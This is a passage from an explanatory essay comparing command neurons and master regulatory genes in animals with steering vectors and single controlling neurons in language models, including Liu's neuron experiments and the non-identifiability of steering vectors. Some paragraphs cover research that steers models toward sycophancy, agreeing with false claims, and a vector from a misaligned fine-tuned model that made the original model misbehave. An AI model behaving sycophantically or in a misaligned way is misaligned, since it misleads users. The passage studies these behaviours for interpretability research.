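Liu gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems and increased the activity of a single neuron. The model kept adding until the similarity reached about 0.3, then switched sharply to multiplication. At about 0.75, its output began to break down. In Qwen 3 4B, a different neuron switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts.

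The arithmetic result is good evidence for a trigger. The neuron's vector is the same for every problem, but the correct product varies. The model would have to change its answer from 7 to 12 for 3 + 4, and from 11 to 30 for 5 + 6. One vector can't contain all these answers, so the model must use its own ability to multiply. Similarly, the vector can select Chinese, but the model has to find the right words for each prompt.

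Liu also ranked neurons by their *gradient*, which measures how much a very small change in a neuron's activity affects the output. In a group of 61 neurons, the one that switched addition to multiplication ranked last. The two-module model shows how extrapolating from small changes can miss a threshold. Liu's explanation is that such a neuron changes the activations in a direction that has little immediate effect on the output but is amplified by later layers.

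Liu deliberately chose neurons that could control behavior, so the results don't show how common such neurons are. Liu measured the thresholds. A model's weights and one ordinary run were enough to estimate roughly when its output would collapse, but not when its behavior would switch. A sharp switch also doesn't require two stable states inside the model. If a model always writes its highest-scoring token, its answer can change suddenly when the score for "12" gradually overtakes the score for "7".

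A third neuron, in Qwen 3.5 2B, provides weaker evidence for the trigger view. Above a similarity of about 0.6, it made the model describe every simple sum as "mathematically impossible". Because the response is the same each time, the neuron's vector might directly make those words more likely, but it could also start a more general tendency to treat problems as unsolvable. Using the same vector on requests unrelated to arithmetic would help distinguish these possibilities. The model should repeat the phrase unchanged if the vector directly makes those words more likely, and raise objections that fit each request if the tendency is general.

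## The view that control is shared among many parts

Liu searched for single neurons that could change a language model's behavior and found some, just as Wiersma had found single fibers that could move a crayfish's abdomen. Supporters of a distributed view argue that these parts stand out because the experimenter selected them. In their account, many parts normally start the behavior together, and intervening strongly enough on any of several others would have had the same effect.

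A neuron that shares control with many others can look like a command neuron in an experiment. Suppose ten neurons excite a movement circuit, and the movement starts when their combined input passes 10 units. When the animal moves spontaneously, each neuron supplies 2 units, for a total of 20. Silencing any one neuron leaves 18, so the movement still starts. But driving one neuron to six times its normal output produces 12 units, which is enough to start the movement. A researcher who tested only that neuron might call it command-like, although the other nine would have passed the same test.

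### Fish that escape without their Mauthner cells

Most bony fish have two very large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. Each sends a fiber across the midline and down the spinal cord, where it excites motor neurons. After a sudden sound or touch, one of the cells fires a single spike. About 2 milliseconds later, the muscles on the opposite side of the body contract and bend the fish into a C shape, usually away from the stimulus. This bend is the first stage of a *C-start*, and in the second stage the fish accelerates away. Fast inhibition normally stops the other Mauthner cell from firing, because if both fired, they would pull the body in both directions at once.

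Like the crayfish's lateral giant, the Mauthner cell looks like a command neuron. It fires just before the escape, and stimulating it can produce a C-start, though usually a weaker one than a real stimulus does. *Alternative neural pathways initiate fast-start responses following lesions of the Mauthner neuron in goldfish* (Eaton, Lavender and Wieland, 1982) reports the removal test. Goldfish whose Mauthner cells had been destroyed still made fast starts, but began them later.

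Some fish species have lost their Mauthner neurons during evolution. In *Fast Start Behaviors of Fish Lacking Mauthner Neurons*, Hale filmed one of them, the toadfish, and recorded from its muscles. Toadfish still made C-starts, which had a pattern like that of a Mauthner escape but performed less well in some respects, so other neurons can organize the movement. Sometimes the toadfish first lunged at the probe and bit it, which suggests that a fish can use the C-start outside a simple reflex.

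Some of these other neurons lie just behind the Mauthner cells and resemble them. *C Starts with Mauthner Cells and Without* reports Kohashi and Oda's finding that these cells can start an escape by themselves. The escape was stronger when a Mauthner cell fired together with one of them than when it fired alone. In zebrafish larvae, a stimulus that fires the Mauthner cell also activates about 60% of the neurons that run from the hindbrain to the spinal cord.

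Goldfish escapes vary, which is further evidence that other neurons contribute. Eaton, DiDomenico and Nissanov (1988), in *Flexible body dynamics of the goldfish C-start*, found that the first stage lasts 15 to 40 milliseconds and turns the fish 30 to 100 degrees. Which of the two Mauthner cells fires can determine whether the fish turns left or right, but a single spike of fixed size can't specify the angle of the turn.

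In *The neural mechanism for directional escape in the goldfish*, Eaton and colleagues (1995) attribute the C-start to a network of brainstem neurons in which the Mauthner cells have the major role in setting the initial direction. Eaton and Emberley similarly credit the Mauthner cell's spike with "a major component" of the first contraction, rather than all of it.

The lesions did delay the fish's escape. Experiments on zebrafish larvae also indicate that the Mauthner cell must fire for the escape to begin as quickly as possible. So, as with the lateral giant, the cell may be necessary for one fast form of escape but not for escape in general.

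### Consensus among descending neurons

The Mauthner cell and the crayfish giant neurons are unusual because each has such a large effect on its own. Rowell, writing about steering in flying locusts, recalled that many descending fibers produced no detectable response, or only part of a movement, when researchers stimulated them one at a time. The researchers explained this by *synergism*, meaning that several fibers must be active together or in sequence to produce the behavior.

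In 1986, Kien suggested replacing the concepts of command fibers and command systems with "consensus". In this account, motor circuits respond to the pattern of activity across many descending fibers, none of which carries a command to walk. The same fiber can contribute to different behaviors depending on what the others are doing. When an experimenter stimulates one fiber, the overall pattern changes, and the animal walks if the new pattern is close enough to the one for walking.

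A consensus need not have fixed members, unlike Kupfermann and Weiss's command system. The walking pattern could involve somewhat different fibers on different occasions, so the cells active during one walk might not be the set that every walk requires.

Kien's proposal was hard to test while researchers could record from only a few descending neurons at once. In *Descending neuron population dynamics during odor-evoked and spontaneous limb-dependent behaviors* (2022), Aymanns, Chen and colleagues recorded from nearly 100. They held each fly in place above a ball that it could turn by walking. The fly's brain neurons made a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and the researchers used a microscope to record the glow in the fibers that run from the brain to the nerve cord. In each fly, they could distinguish 75 to 95 spots, most of them probably single fibers.

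They then measured how well each neuron's activity accounted for what the fly was doing. Activity best matched walking in about 60% of the neurons and head grooming in about 15%. Different but overlapping subsets of the walking neurons were active during different walks. Many of the walking neurons were related to turning, but far fewer were related to speed, and only weakly.

Aymanns and colleagues tested whether so many neurons are active because each sensory situation has its own route to the legs. They alternated humid air with two odors, one attractive and the other probably aversive. Much the same neurons were active during walking with or without an odor. So separate routes for different smells don't explain the large number of active neurons, although sights or touches might still recruit different ones.

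These recordings fit a consensus, but recordings alone don't show which neurons help cause walking. They also missed a lower region of the brain with at least 41 descending neurons, including some that can drive grooming. Stimulating DNp09 recruits other descending neurons, so one pair of cells could in principle activate the whole group, which would support the trigger view.

Activation experiments provide evidence for both shared control and command neurons. Aymanns and colleagues cite a screen in which activating most types of descending neuron produced only small changes in walking or grooming. If each type commanded its own behavior, the screen should have produced many distinct actions. But they also list single pairs of neurons that can produce escape, landing or grooming of the antennae. They suggest that a few command-like neurons may drive an action while others adjust it, so neurons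 with different roles would share control.

### Eye genes that regulate one another

Geneticists found a similar problem with calling *eyeless* a master regulator. *Dynamic Rewiring of the Drosophila Retinal Determination Network Switches Its Function* (Atkins, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes the *retinal determination network*, a set of about 20 factors that directs the development of the fly's eye. Its core consists of *twin of eyeless*, *eyeless*, *sine oculis*, *eyes absent* and *dachshund*. A fly needs each of these five genes for normal eyes, and switching on any one of them in other imaginal discs can produce extra eyes. Because all five genes meet both criteria, meeting them isn't enough to show that one gene is the master of eye development.

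The five genes can have such similar effects because they activate one another. *Twin of eyeless* switches on *eyeless*, which then switches on *sine oculis*, *eyes absent* and *dachshund*. The Sine oculis protein keeps *eyeless*, *dachshund* and its own gene active. Activity that starts in one part of the network can therefore spread both downstream and upstream.

One of these loops later reverses. When the morphogenetic furrow passes, *eyeless* activity falls sharply. When Atkins and colleagues kept *eyeless* active in some cells after the furrow had passed, those cells failed to become nerve cells. So *eyeless*, which can start an eye in a leg disc, must be turned down before the eye's own light-sensing cells can form.

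To find out what turns *eyeless* down, the researchers removed *sine oculis* from small patches of the disc. In patches ahead of the furrow, *eyeless* became less active, as expected if *sine oculis* sustains it. In patches behind the furrow, *eyeless* was strongly active when it should have been nearly silent. So *sine oculis* supports *eyeless* at first and suppresses it later.

The Sine oculis protein first supports and later suppresses *eyeless* through the same short piece of DNA. Atkins and colleagues attached the control region of *eyeless* to a gene for a fluorescent protein, then altered the site where Sine oculis binds. The glow gradually faded ahead of the furrow and appeared behind it. Sine oculis also needed *eyes absent* to suppress *eyeless*, but not to support it earlier. The same regulator can thus have opposite effects at one site, depending on the state of the cell.

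These findings are hard to fit into a chain of command, because a gene that *eyeless* activates also helps to shut *eyeless* down. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that *eyeless* starts the process, since a gene can start a process and be shut down later.

But the gene that starts the process must itself be activated. *Master regulatory genes; telling them what to do* (Baker, 2001), published before the discovery of the reversal, discusses evidence from Kumar and Moses that *eyeless* takes on its role as a master regulator much later than biologists had thought. It does so under the influence of the Notch and EGFR pathways, through which cells respond to signals from their neighbors. The decision to make an eye therefore depends partly on signals between cells. One can also ask what controls those signals, so a gene may appear to be at the top only because researchers stopped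 tracing the causes there.

The known network has continued to grow. Drewell and Dresch (2025), in *Identification of novel components of the retinal determination gene network*, draw it with 21 components, including four signals that pass between cells, and many feedback loops. They still place *eyeless* and *twin of eyeless* at its "very pinnacle". Yet neither of the two fly embryo cell lines they studied looks like eye tissue, even though one of these genes is active in each line while the other is nearly silent.

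In the line with active *eyeless*, three other core genes were mostly inactive. Drewell and Dresch suggest that the cells lacked two proteins that help *eyeless* activate its targets, and had too much of a protein that represses those targets. Low expression of *eyeless* could also have contributed. It accounted for only 2.8 of every million gene transcripts in that line, about an eighth of the figure for *twin of eyeless* in the other line. The comparison therefore gives only modest evidence that *eyeless* needs partners, but it shows that an active gene at the "pinnacle" does not necessarily activate the rest of the network.

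In *Expanding the fly eye gene regulatory network*, Navarro, Torres and colleagues (2026) compared the fruit fly with a hoverfly; the two lineages split about 90 million years ago. They found a shared core of 106 eye genes, 22 of them for transcription factors. They linked a transcription factor to a gene if both were active in the developing eye and an accessible stretch of DNA near the gene contained a site where the factor could bind. By this criterion, the 22 factors were heavily interconnected.

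The two species shared only some links, and the amount of change varied from gene to gene. Both make compound eyes, so the program does not seem to depend on one fixed set of connections. Most of the links are predictions, but Navarro and colleagues tested one in fruit flies and confirmed that the gene *lozenge* represses *dachshund*. They also note that the hardest test for models of this kind, which has yet to be done, is to predict how the eye will change when a researcher disturbs a particular part.

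### Muscle without MyoD

The gene *MyoD* is another case where activation suggested more control than removal later confirmed. It can turn fibroblasts into muscle cells, but in 1992 Michael Rudnicki and colleagues reported that mice without it had apparently normal muscle. A related gene, *Myf5*, was more active than usual in these mice. Mice without *Myf5* also formed muscle, although they had defective ribs.

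In 1993 Rudnicki's group reported that newborn mice lacking both MyoD and Myf5 had no skeletal muscle, could not move and soon died. Mice lacking only one of the genes had still formed muscle because the other gene could compensate enough for its loss.

Researchers later discovered that the mutation in *Myf5* had also disrupted a neighboring gene, *Mrf4*. When they made mice that lacked MyoD and *Myf5* but still had normal *Mrf4* activity, some muscle formed in the embryos. So at least three related genes can start cells developing into muscle. Each would have looked dispensable if removed alone, although an animal that loses the functions of all three cannot make skeletal muscle.

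### Many steering vectors with the same effect

The corresponding claim for language models is that many different vectors can produce the same behavior. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) calls a vector *identifiable* if only scaled copies of it would produce the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength. The paper argues that steering vectors are not identifiable for a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer but has no other constraints on what the right vector must be.

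Their proof assumes that the model's computation is smooth, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that at least some changes to the activations affect the output. It also uses an approximation that is most accurate for small interventions:

o(h + a v) ≈ o(h) + a J v

The symbols h, v and a mean the same as in the steering formula. The output o is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens. J, the *Jacobian*, is a table of numbers that converts a small change in the activations into a change in those scores.

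Suppose there is a vector n that has no effect on the scores, so that J n = 0. Such vectors make up the *null space* of J. Adding n to the steering vector then changes nothing:

J(v + n) = J v + J n = J v

Any multiple of n would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For example, suppose activations have three entries, and J keeps the first two and drops the third. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) both change the scores by (2, 1), yet their cosine similarity is only about 0.41.

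The argument depends on whether there are directions in which changing the model's activations has no effect on its output. A model scores about 50,000 possible tokens but has only a few thousand entries in its activation vector, so a change in any direction could in principle affect its output. The effect of a change also varies from prompt to prompt, and a direction counts only if it has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have little effect in practice. As evidence, they report that activations at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions.

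That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows the directions in which activations vary between prompts, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the directions that affect the output. They also used only 200 prompts. If they took one activation vector from each, the vectors could have varied in at most 199 dimensions, however many the model uses.

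Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on Llama and on Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered the model on 100 new prompts, once with the original vector and once after adding a random vector perpendicular to it. Other models scored how strongly the answers showed the trait. The difference between the two conditions averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treated any difference below 0.2 as negligible.

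When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, however, it changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. A vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain that the random vector causes scattered changes that do not push the trait in a consistent direction. This is plausible, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the proof does, namely that many vectors can give the same trait score while producing noticeably different outputs.

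The researchers also compared vectors extracted in two ways, from the usual difference of averages and from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers compared the steered answers only with each other, so the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect on the trait. Kelkar and colleagues provide firmer evidence with their critical-role directions, because they measured how much each vector reduced sycophancy.

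### Shared control and unequal influence

None of these results shows that the parts have equal influence. In the example of the ten neurons, suppose one normally supplies 12 units and the other nine still supply 2 each. Silencing the strong neuron lowers the total from 30 to 18, which is still enough to start the movement. But the strong neuron can start the movement alone at its normal output, and none of the others can. Silencing one neuron at a time would not distinguish this network from the one in which all ten were equal.

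Defenders of control points can therefore accept that control is redundant and still argue that some parts are privileged. For example, a single spike in the Mauthner cell, its normal output, is enough to start a C-start, so triggering the escape doesn't require an unnatural barrage of pulses. Zebrafish also make a slower, more variable escape from weaker threats, which researchers traced to 38 hindbrain neurons separate from the fast pathway. Escape has several routes, but each can still depend on a small number of cells.

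A similar reply applies to the genes. Five core genes can induce extra eyes, but the shared network has more than 100, and most genes that an eye uses could not start one. The five may also differ from one another, since *sine oculis* may produce an eye only by activating *eyeless*. Switching on *sine oculis* in tissue without a working *eyeless* gene would test this. The muscle genes form a small, closely related family, so rejecting the idea of a single master gene does not imply that every gene in a muscle cell shares control.

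For language models, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) treats non-identifiability as a theoretical limit on steering, but it also cites work that traces control of personas to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The proof is compatible with a privileged direction. Two vectors that have the same effect under the approximation can differ only by something in the null space, so their parts outside it must be identical. In the example with three entries, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have the same effect because they share the part that the model responds to. The proof thus shows that a researcher may have extracted a useful direction along with irrelevant additions, but not that many unrelated directions control the trait.

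Kelkar's results are harder to explain this way, because the critical roles lowered sycophancy but the agreeable ones did not reliably raise it. There may therefore be more ways to reduce sycophancy than to increase it, and the number of parts that share control of a behavior may depend on whether a researcher is trying to start or stop it.

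## How much of the behavior depends on what receives the signal

The trigger view predicts that changing the parts that receive the signal will change the behavior. The shared-control view predicts, more specifically, that activating one part without the others should produce only a fragment of the behavior. Researchers can test both predictions by removing or altering the receiving parts.

### Stimulating the same neurons with and without a head

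Braun and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on three sets of command-like neurons in the fruit fly: DNp09, the moonwalker neurons and aDN2, a pair that makes a fly clean its antennae. They used light to activate one set at a time while recording from other descending neurons in the lowest part of the brain. Each set activated more of these neurons than the same light did in control flies. DNp09 had the strongest effect, followed closely by aDN2, and the moonwalker neurons had the weakest.

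Connections within the brain are enough for DNp09 to activate the other descending neurons. The researchers cut the nerve cord near its front end, which severed the fibers that could have carried the signal back up to the brain. Stimulating DNp09 still activated the other neurons. In a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a fly's brain and the connections between them, the DNp09 neurons connect directly to 32 other descending neurons, the aDN2 neurons to 23 and the moonwalker neurons to 14. This is the same order as in the recordings.

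The researchers then stimulated five flies of each kind before and after cutting off their heads, ten times in each condition. Backward walking survived, so decapitation does not in itself prevent stepping, although with only five flies the experiment could have missed a modest weakening. In the headless flies, DNp09 no longer produced walking but still made the abdomen contract, and aDN2 no longer produced grooming but still moved the front legs toward the neck. Intact flies also made both movements as part of a larger response, so the movements that remained look like the part of the behavior that each pair of neurons produces through its own connections to the nerve cord.

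Braun and colleagues next used the connectome to predict what decapitation would do to nine more sets of neurons. They expected it to disrupt the behavior if the neurons had many partners among the descending neurons, and to leave it intact if they had few or none. The results matched:

| Neurons | Partners | Intact fly | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNb02 | many | turns | bends its front legs |
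| DNa01 | many | turns | does not turn |
| DNa02 | many | turns | does not turn |
| DNp42 | many | backs away | does not back away |
| aDN1 | many | grooms its antennae | moves its front legs without coordination |
| DNg14 | none | dips and vibrates its abdomen | does the same |
| oviDN | few or none | curls its abdomen downward | does the same |
| DNg11 | few or none | rubs its front legs together | does the same |
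| Mute | few or none | extends its egg-laying organ | does the same |

Braun and colleagues call neurons with many partners "broadcasters" and those with few or none "standalone" neurons, with a continuum between them. The typical descending neuron connects to four others, 44% connect to two or fewer, and a few connect to more than 80. The fly's giant fibers, which trigger its escape jump, have only three or four partners each, and earlier experiments showed that they work in headless flies. However, the number of partners doesn't strictly determine whether a neuron needs them. The moonwalker neurons have more partners than most descending neurons do, yet they can work without them.

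Decapitation removes any steady signal from the brain that keeps the leg circuits ready to respond, as well as the recruited neurons and the sense organs. Another possible explanation is that complicated movements may need more support from the brain in general, whichever neurons start them. Broadcasters produced walking, turning and grooming, while most of the standalone neurons produced simple movements such as a dip of the abdomen.

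Backward walking does not clearly rule this out, even though it is complicated and survived decapitation. Braun and colleagues found that it depends on active movement of the hind legs alone, whereas active movement of any two pairs of legs can drive forward walking. They suggest that a neuron needs more partners if its behavior involves more joints. If so, the number of partners increases with the complexity of the movement, and comparing these twelve sets of neurons cannot separate their effects. Silencing only the 32 partners of DNp09 in a fly with its head intact would be a cleaner test.

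Even with this uncertainty, the experiment shows how command and shared control can be compatible. Two DNp09 cells are enough to make an intact fly walk, but probably only because other descending neurons join in. Connections run mainly from the command-like neurons to their partners and rarely back, so the influence is unequal. A few cells could therefore trigger walking even though the fly needs many more to walk.

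Whether a neuron is a control point or part of the program then depends on the behavior. DNp09 directly excites DNb02 and DNa02. Activating either of these two neurons makes a fly turn, so they are control points for turning, but they may also be part of the program for walking forward.

Other descending neurons can also block a signal. Braun and colleagues sorted the whole network into clusters and found that neurons mostly excite others in their own cluster and inhibit those in other clusters. Four neurons in a cluster associated with take-off inhibit 96, 86, 45 and 41 neurons in a cluster associated with walking. A command to walk might therefore have less effect on a fly that is about to take off. The researchers inferred this competition from the wiring and did not test it.

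### How the command to walk backward divides among the legs

The moonwalker neurons can work without the brain, but they still depend on the circuits in the nerve cord. Feng and colleagues first tested which legs flies need to walk backward by cutting the tips off one pair of legs at a time. This left the joints intact but prevented those legs from gripping the ground. When the moonwalker neurons were active, flies could still walk backward without their front or middle leg tips, but not without their hind leg tips, even though their hind legs kept making stepping movements.

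The researchers then used two methods to look for the cells that receive the signal. A genetic method that labels a neuron's likely partners identified 65 kinds of cell, and recordings during stimulation identified 33 kinds that responded. Twenty kinds appeared in both searches. Silencing some of these cells impaired backward walking, often without affecting forward walking, so backward walking depends partly on cells that forward walking does not need.

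LBL40 cells drive the power stroke by bending the hind leg, and LUL130 cells lift the leg. To separate their roles, Feng and colleagues used red light to keep the moonwalker neurons active in headless flies and blue light to silence either LBL40 or LUL130. Silencing LBL40 made the hind legs bend more slowly and less far. When LUL130 was silenced, the legs bent at the normal speed but stayed on the ground too long and folded too far before lifting. Silencing one recipient of the command therefore impaired one part of the step and left other parts working.

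These parts also do more than drive individual muscles. A five-millisecond flash of light that activated LUL130 in the hind legs produced a coordinated movement at three joints. When the researchers activated LUL130 in all six legs for five seconds, the legs stepped in an alternating pattern like the one flies normally use to walk forward. So a neuron that contributes to backward walking can start a different pattern when the moonwalker neurons are silent. LUL130 seems to be a small trigger itself, and its effect depends on what the rest of the leg circuits are doing.

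The timing must also come from elsewhere. The moonwalker neurons stay active throughout a bout of backward walking, but LBL40 and LUL130 presumably have to alternate within each step. Feng and colleagues think sensory signals from the legs mostly determine when each one fires. They propose that the moonwalker neurons make many small changes that together push the leg circuits from one stable state to another, instead of operating a single switch for direction. They studied only two of several dozen kinds of recipient in detail, and they acknowledge that the rest could still include such a switch.

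Even if the moonwalker neurons represent "backward", the details of the adult fly's steps depend on the legs' circuits and sensors. Researchers can disrupt these details one at a time by interfering with those circuits and sensors.

### A command neuron for cricket song

Male crickets sing by opening and closing their front wings, and each closing makes a pulse of sound. A pair of command neurons descending from the brain starts the song by firing steadily. According to the University of Cambridge's *Neural Control of Singing Behaviour*, stimulating these neurons makes the cricket sing and inhibiting them blocks singing, so they are both sufficient and necessary for the song.

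Yet Hedwig's 2000 paper on the cricket neuron, *Control of cricket stridulation by a command neuron*, is subtitled "efficacy depends on behavioural state". A neuron can therefore pass both tests and still vary in how well it controls the behavior. Kupfermann and Weiss's definition does not specify the state in which to apply the tests. If one laboratory stimulated the neuron in a receptive cricket and another in an unreceptive one, they could disagree about whether it was sufficient even if neither made a mistake.

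Cricket song can also be compared across species, because related crickets produce very different pulse patterns. Lin (2021), in *Behavioural and neural studies of male singing and female phonotaxis behaviour*, recorded from a similar brain neuron in each of three species. Exciting the neuron started the calling song in two species and song-like wing movements in the third. Inhibiting it stopped the song or the movements. Lin suggests that the three species may have inherited the neuron from a common ancestor. If so, much the same command starts a different song in each species, just as mouse *Pax6* triggered the development of a fly eye when expressed in a fly.

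The differences between the songs seem to arise farther down. The cricket's wings are on its thorax, but much of the circuit that produces the song's rhythm is in a chain of nerve centers in the abdomen. Lin and Hedwig (2021), in *Lesions of abdominal connectives reveal a conserved organization of the calling song*, cut the nerve cord at different points in four species. A cut between the thorax and the first separate abdominal center eliminated the song in every species. A cut just behind that center left males able to make only single pulses, with no larger pattern.

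The effect of a cut one step farther back depended on the species. It did not change the song of a cricket that produces a continuous trill, but it lengthened the chirps of a species that sings in short groups of pulses and removed the longer phrases from the songs of two others. Making pulses and arranging them into a song are therefore at least partly separate abilities. A cut severs every fiber that passes through that point, so these results show only roughly where each ability is located.

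Grasshoppers provide similar evidence, although their song circuit is in the thorax. The review *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* describes how Hedwig removed the relevant part of the nerve cord and passed a constant current into it, which produced the normal song pattern. Since a steady current can replace the brain's command, the command cannot contain the exact pattern of movement. In another experiment, Ronacher split the grasshopper's thoracic nerve centers down the middle. Each side still produced an almost normal rhythm, but the two sides no longer coordinated properly, so the full pattern also depends on the connection between them.

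### The few places where an extra eye can form

Researchers can activate the same gene in different parts of an imaginal disc to see how much its effect depends on location. In *Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia*, Salzer and Kumar (2010) used 219 fly strains, each with a different pattern of GAL4 activity, to switch on eight eye-related genes singly and in 15 pairs. Of the 5,037 combinations (219 × 23), fewer than 2% produced extra eyes, though the paper's text gives the number as 89 and a note to its table gives 57.

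That percentage does not measure how many cells can form an eye, because some combinations killed the flies, usually as embryos, and many of the 219 patterns may have missed the right cells or the right time. The locations of the extra eyes are more informative. In the discs that form the eyes, antennae, legs, wings and halteres, every extra eye came from one of nine small groups of cells. Even when a gene was active across a large part of a disc, only cells in these "hot spots" became light-sensing cells.

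A stronger signal did not remove the restriction. Flies with two added copies of *eyeless* had extra eyes of the same size and in the same places as those of flies with one. This counts against the idea that the other cells had received too little of the gene's product, although some cells might respond to a much larger increase.

Combining different genes had a small effect. In about 0.7% of the 3,285 two-gene combinations, an eye appeared in a tissue where neither gene alone had produced one under the same GAL4 pattern. For example, *eyeless* and *eyes absent* together produced eyes on the genitals and the labellum, the tip of the fly's mouthparts. So a second member of the retinal determination network can sometimes supply what a tissue lacks, as the shared-control view predicts. But in the main discs, pairs still produced eyes only in the nine hot spots.

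Competence also comes in degrees, so a trigger can start a program that the receiving cells do not finish. Salzer and Kumar stained the discs for the proteins of two other eye genes, *eyes absent* and *dachshund*. Some cells did not respond to the added gene at all. Others switched on the eye genes, but only the most responsive became light-sensing cells. The zone where the eye genes were active was always larger than the eye that formed inside it.

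The tissue also affects how the program runs. In one type of fly, light-sensing cells first appeared in the wing about seven hours into the pupal stage, when the normal eyes were already well advanced. Salzer and Kumar often saw no sign of a morphogenetic furrow, and the cells at the edges of an extra eye looked as mature as those in the middle. Halder and colleagues, however, had inferred a furrow from the orderly sequence of cells in an antennal disc. Different tissues may therefore reach a similar result in different ways. These differences would be hard to explain if *eyeless* contained a fixed timetable for building an eye.

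Salzer and Kumar conclude that an extra eye is more a result of a few unusually changeable cells taking on a new fate than of one genetic program overriding another. Three of the hot spots are in or near places where disc cells had changed fate in earlier experiments without an added eye gene. Salzer and Kumar suggest that the other six may be similar, but they had no direct evidence for this.

### What makes a cell competent

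Decapentaplegic (Dpp), a signaling protein that affects cells differently depending on its concentration, partly explains the hot spots. *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism* reports that, in wing discs, Dpp assists *eyeless* by helping to switch on other eye genes and by reducing the activity of the Polycomb genes, whose proteins keep unused genes shut off.

The second effect depends on the protein dTak1. When the researchers reduced its activity, the wing cells made about 30–40% less of the Eyes absent and Dachshund proteins, and far fewer of them became light-sensing cells. Weakening a Polycomb gene in the same discs largely reversed the loss. The researchers concluded that the eye genes must be active above a threshold before a wing cell can become part of an eye.

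Normal eyes developed without dTak1. For *eyeless* to start eye development in a wing cell, the cell must therefore release genes that its own development has silenced, a step that *eyeless* does not require in the eye disc.

Dpp cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Salzer and Kumar's nine hot spots are outside the region where Dpp is active, and many cells inside the region do not respond. Weakening Polycomb genes increased the number of light-sensing cells but did not enlarge the area in which the eye genes were active. Something else must set the boundaries of that area, and the researchers suggest another signaling protein, Hedgehog.

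The researchers also disagree with Salzer and Kumar about the size of the hot spots. They found light-sensing cells along the whole strip of the wing disc where Dpp is active, well beyond the hot spot. But when they blocked the dTak1 pathway, the few light-sensing cells that remained were in some cases within the hot spots, where Polycomb activity is naturally low. The hot spots may therefore be where an eye forms most easily rather than the only places it can form.

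### The same vector in different prompts and models

In a language model, the receiver of a trait direction is everything that later layers compute from the steered activations. It changes with each prompt, because the prompt determines the activations the vector is added to. So a vector added at the same strength every time can still have very different effects on behavior.

Suppose a model chooses between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, and m is the score for agreeing minus the score for disagreeing. The probability that it agrees is:

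p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Suppose steering always raises m by 2. If m starts at −6, the probability of agreement rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. If m starts at −1, it rises from 27% to 73%, and if m starts at 4, it rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. A researcher who counted answers might conclude that the vector controls agreement on some questions and not on others, although it raised m by the same amount on all of them.

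This complicates the interpretation of Vennemeyer and colleagues' result, in which a vector made a model agree with more false claims but hardly changed its agreement with true ones. The model may represent the two kinds of agreement separately, and the separate directions they found support this. But if a model already agrees with nearly every true claim, its agreement with true claims also has little room to increase.

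A change in the strength of the effect is therefore weak evidence about where a trait's content lies, because a unified feature, a trigger and one of many contributing parts could all have more influence on prompts where the model is close to changing its answer. The content of the response is better evidence. When Liu's single neuron made Llama multiply instead of add, each problem had a different right answer, so the prompt and the rest of the model had to supply it.

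Adding a vector from one model to another is more like moving a gene into another animal. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues added a vector from a misaligned fine-tuned model to the original model, the original model misbehaved too. It could therefore already respond to the vector without the fine-tuned weights.

That experiment alone does not show whether the content of the misbehavior was in the vector or in the original model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. They took persona vectors from very early in OLMo 3's training and found that these could still steer the finished chat model. A model at that stage has learned very little of what the finished model uses to hold a conversation. The vector may have carried a rough distinction, such as the one between flattering and neutral text, but the finished model must have supplied most of the skill needed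 to flatter a particular user.

The receiver may also determine whether a trait looks like one thing or several. Baez and colleagues could swap their vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma with little effect, but not in Llama. They extracted separate vectors from each model, so the difference could come from the vectors, the layers that respond to them, or both. Biologists could separate these possibilities by putting the same gene into different animals. Researchers can't copy a vector from Gemma into Llama, but they can move one between versions of the same model if fine-tuning has left the meaning of the coordinates mostly unchanged.

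*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* cites work that traces control of personas to particular attention heads, and the same caution applies to that work. A few heads could be enough to control a persona because their output already contains most of it, or because many later parts of the model respond to that output, as many descending neurons respond to DNp09.

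## Whether artificial activation shows what a control point normally does

Artificially activating a part shows what it can do, but it might do less, or something different, without intervention. This difference matters most for the shared-control view, because strong artificial activation can make one of many contributors look like the main controller.

### Sufficient against a background

*"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018) argues that biologists who call a part "necessary and sufficient" misapply formal logic, where P is sufficient for Q only if Q holds whenever P does. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) restates the main example from that paper. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so every polygon with those properties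 is a square.

A gene isn't logically sufficient for the structure it can induce. *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience*, a 2018 editorial in Nature, uses *eyeless* as its example. If the gene were logically sufficient for a retina, a retina would develop wherever the gene exists, and it exists in nearly every cell of the fly. Even an active copy isn't enough, since most cells in a leg or wing disc don't form an eye in response to it.

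If P is the activation, Q the behavior and B the background, the experiments support only the weaker of these two statements:

P → Q (logical sufficiency)

(P and B) → Q (what an activation experiment can show)

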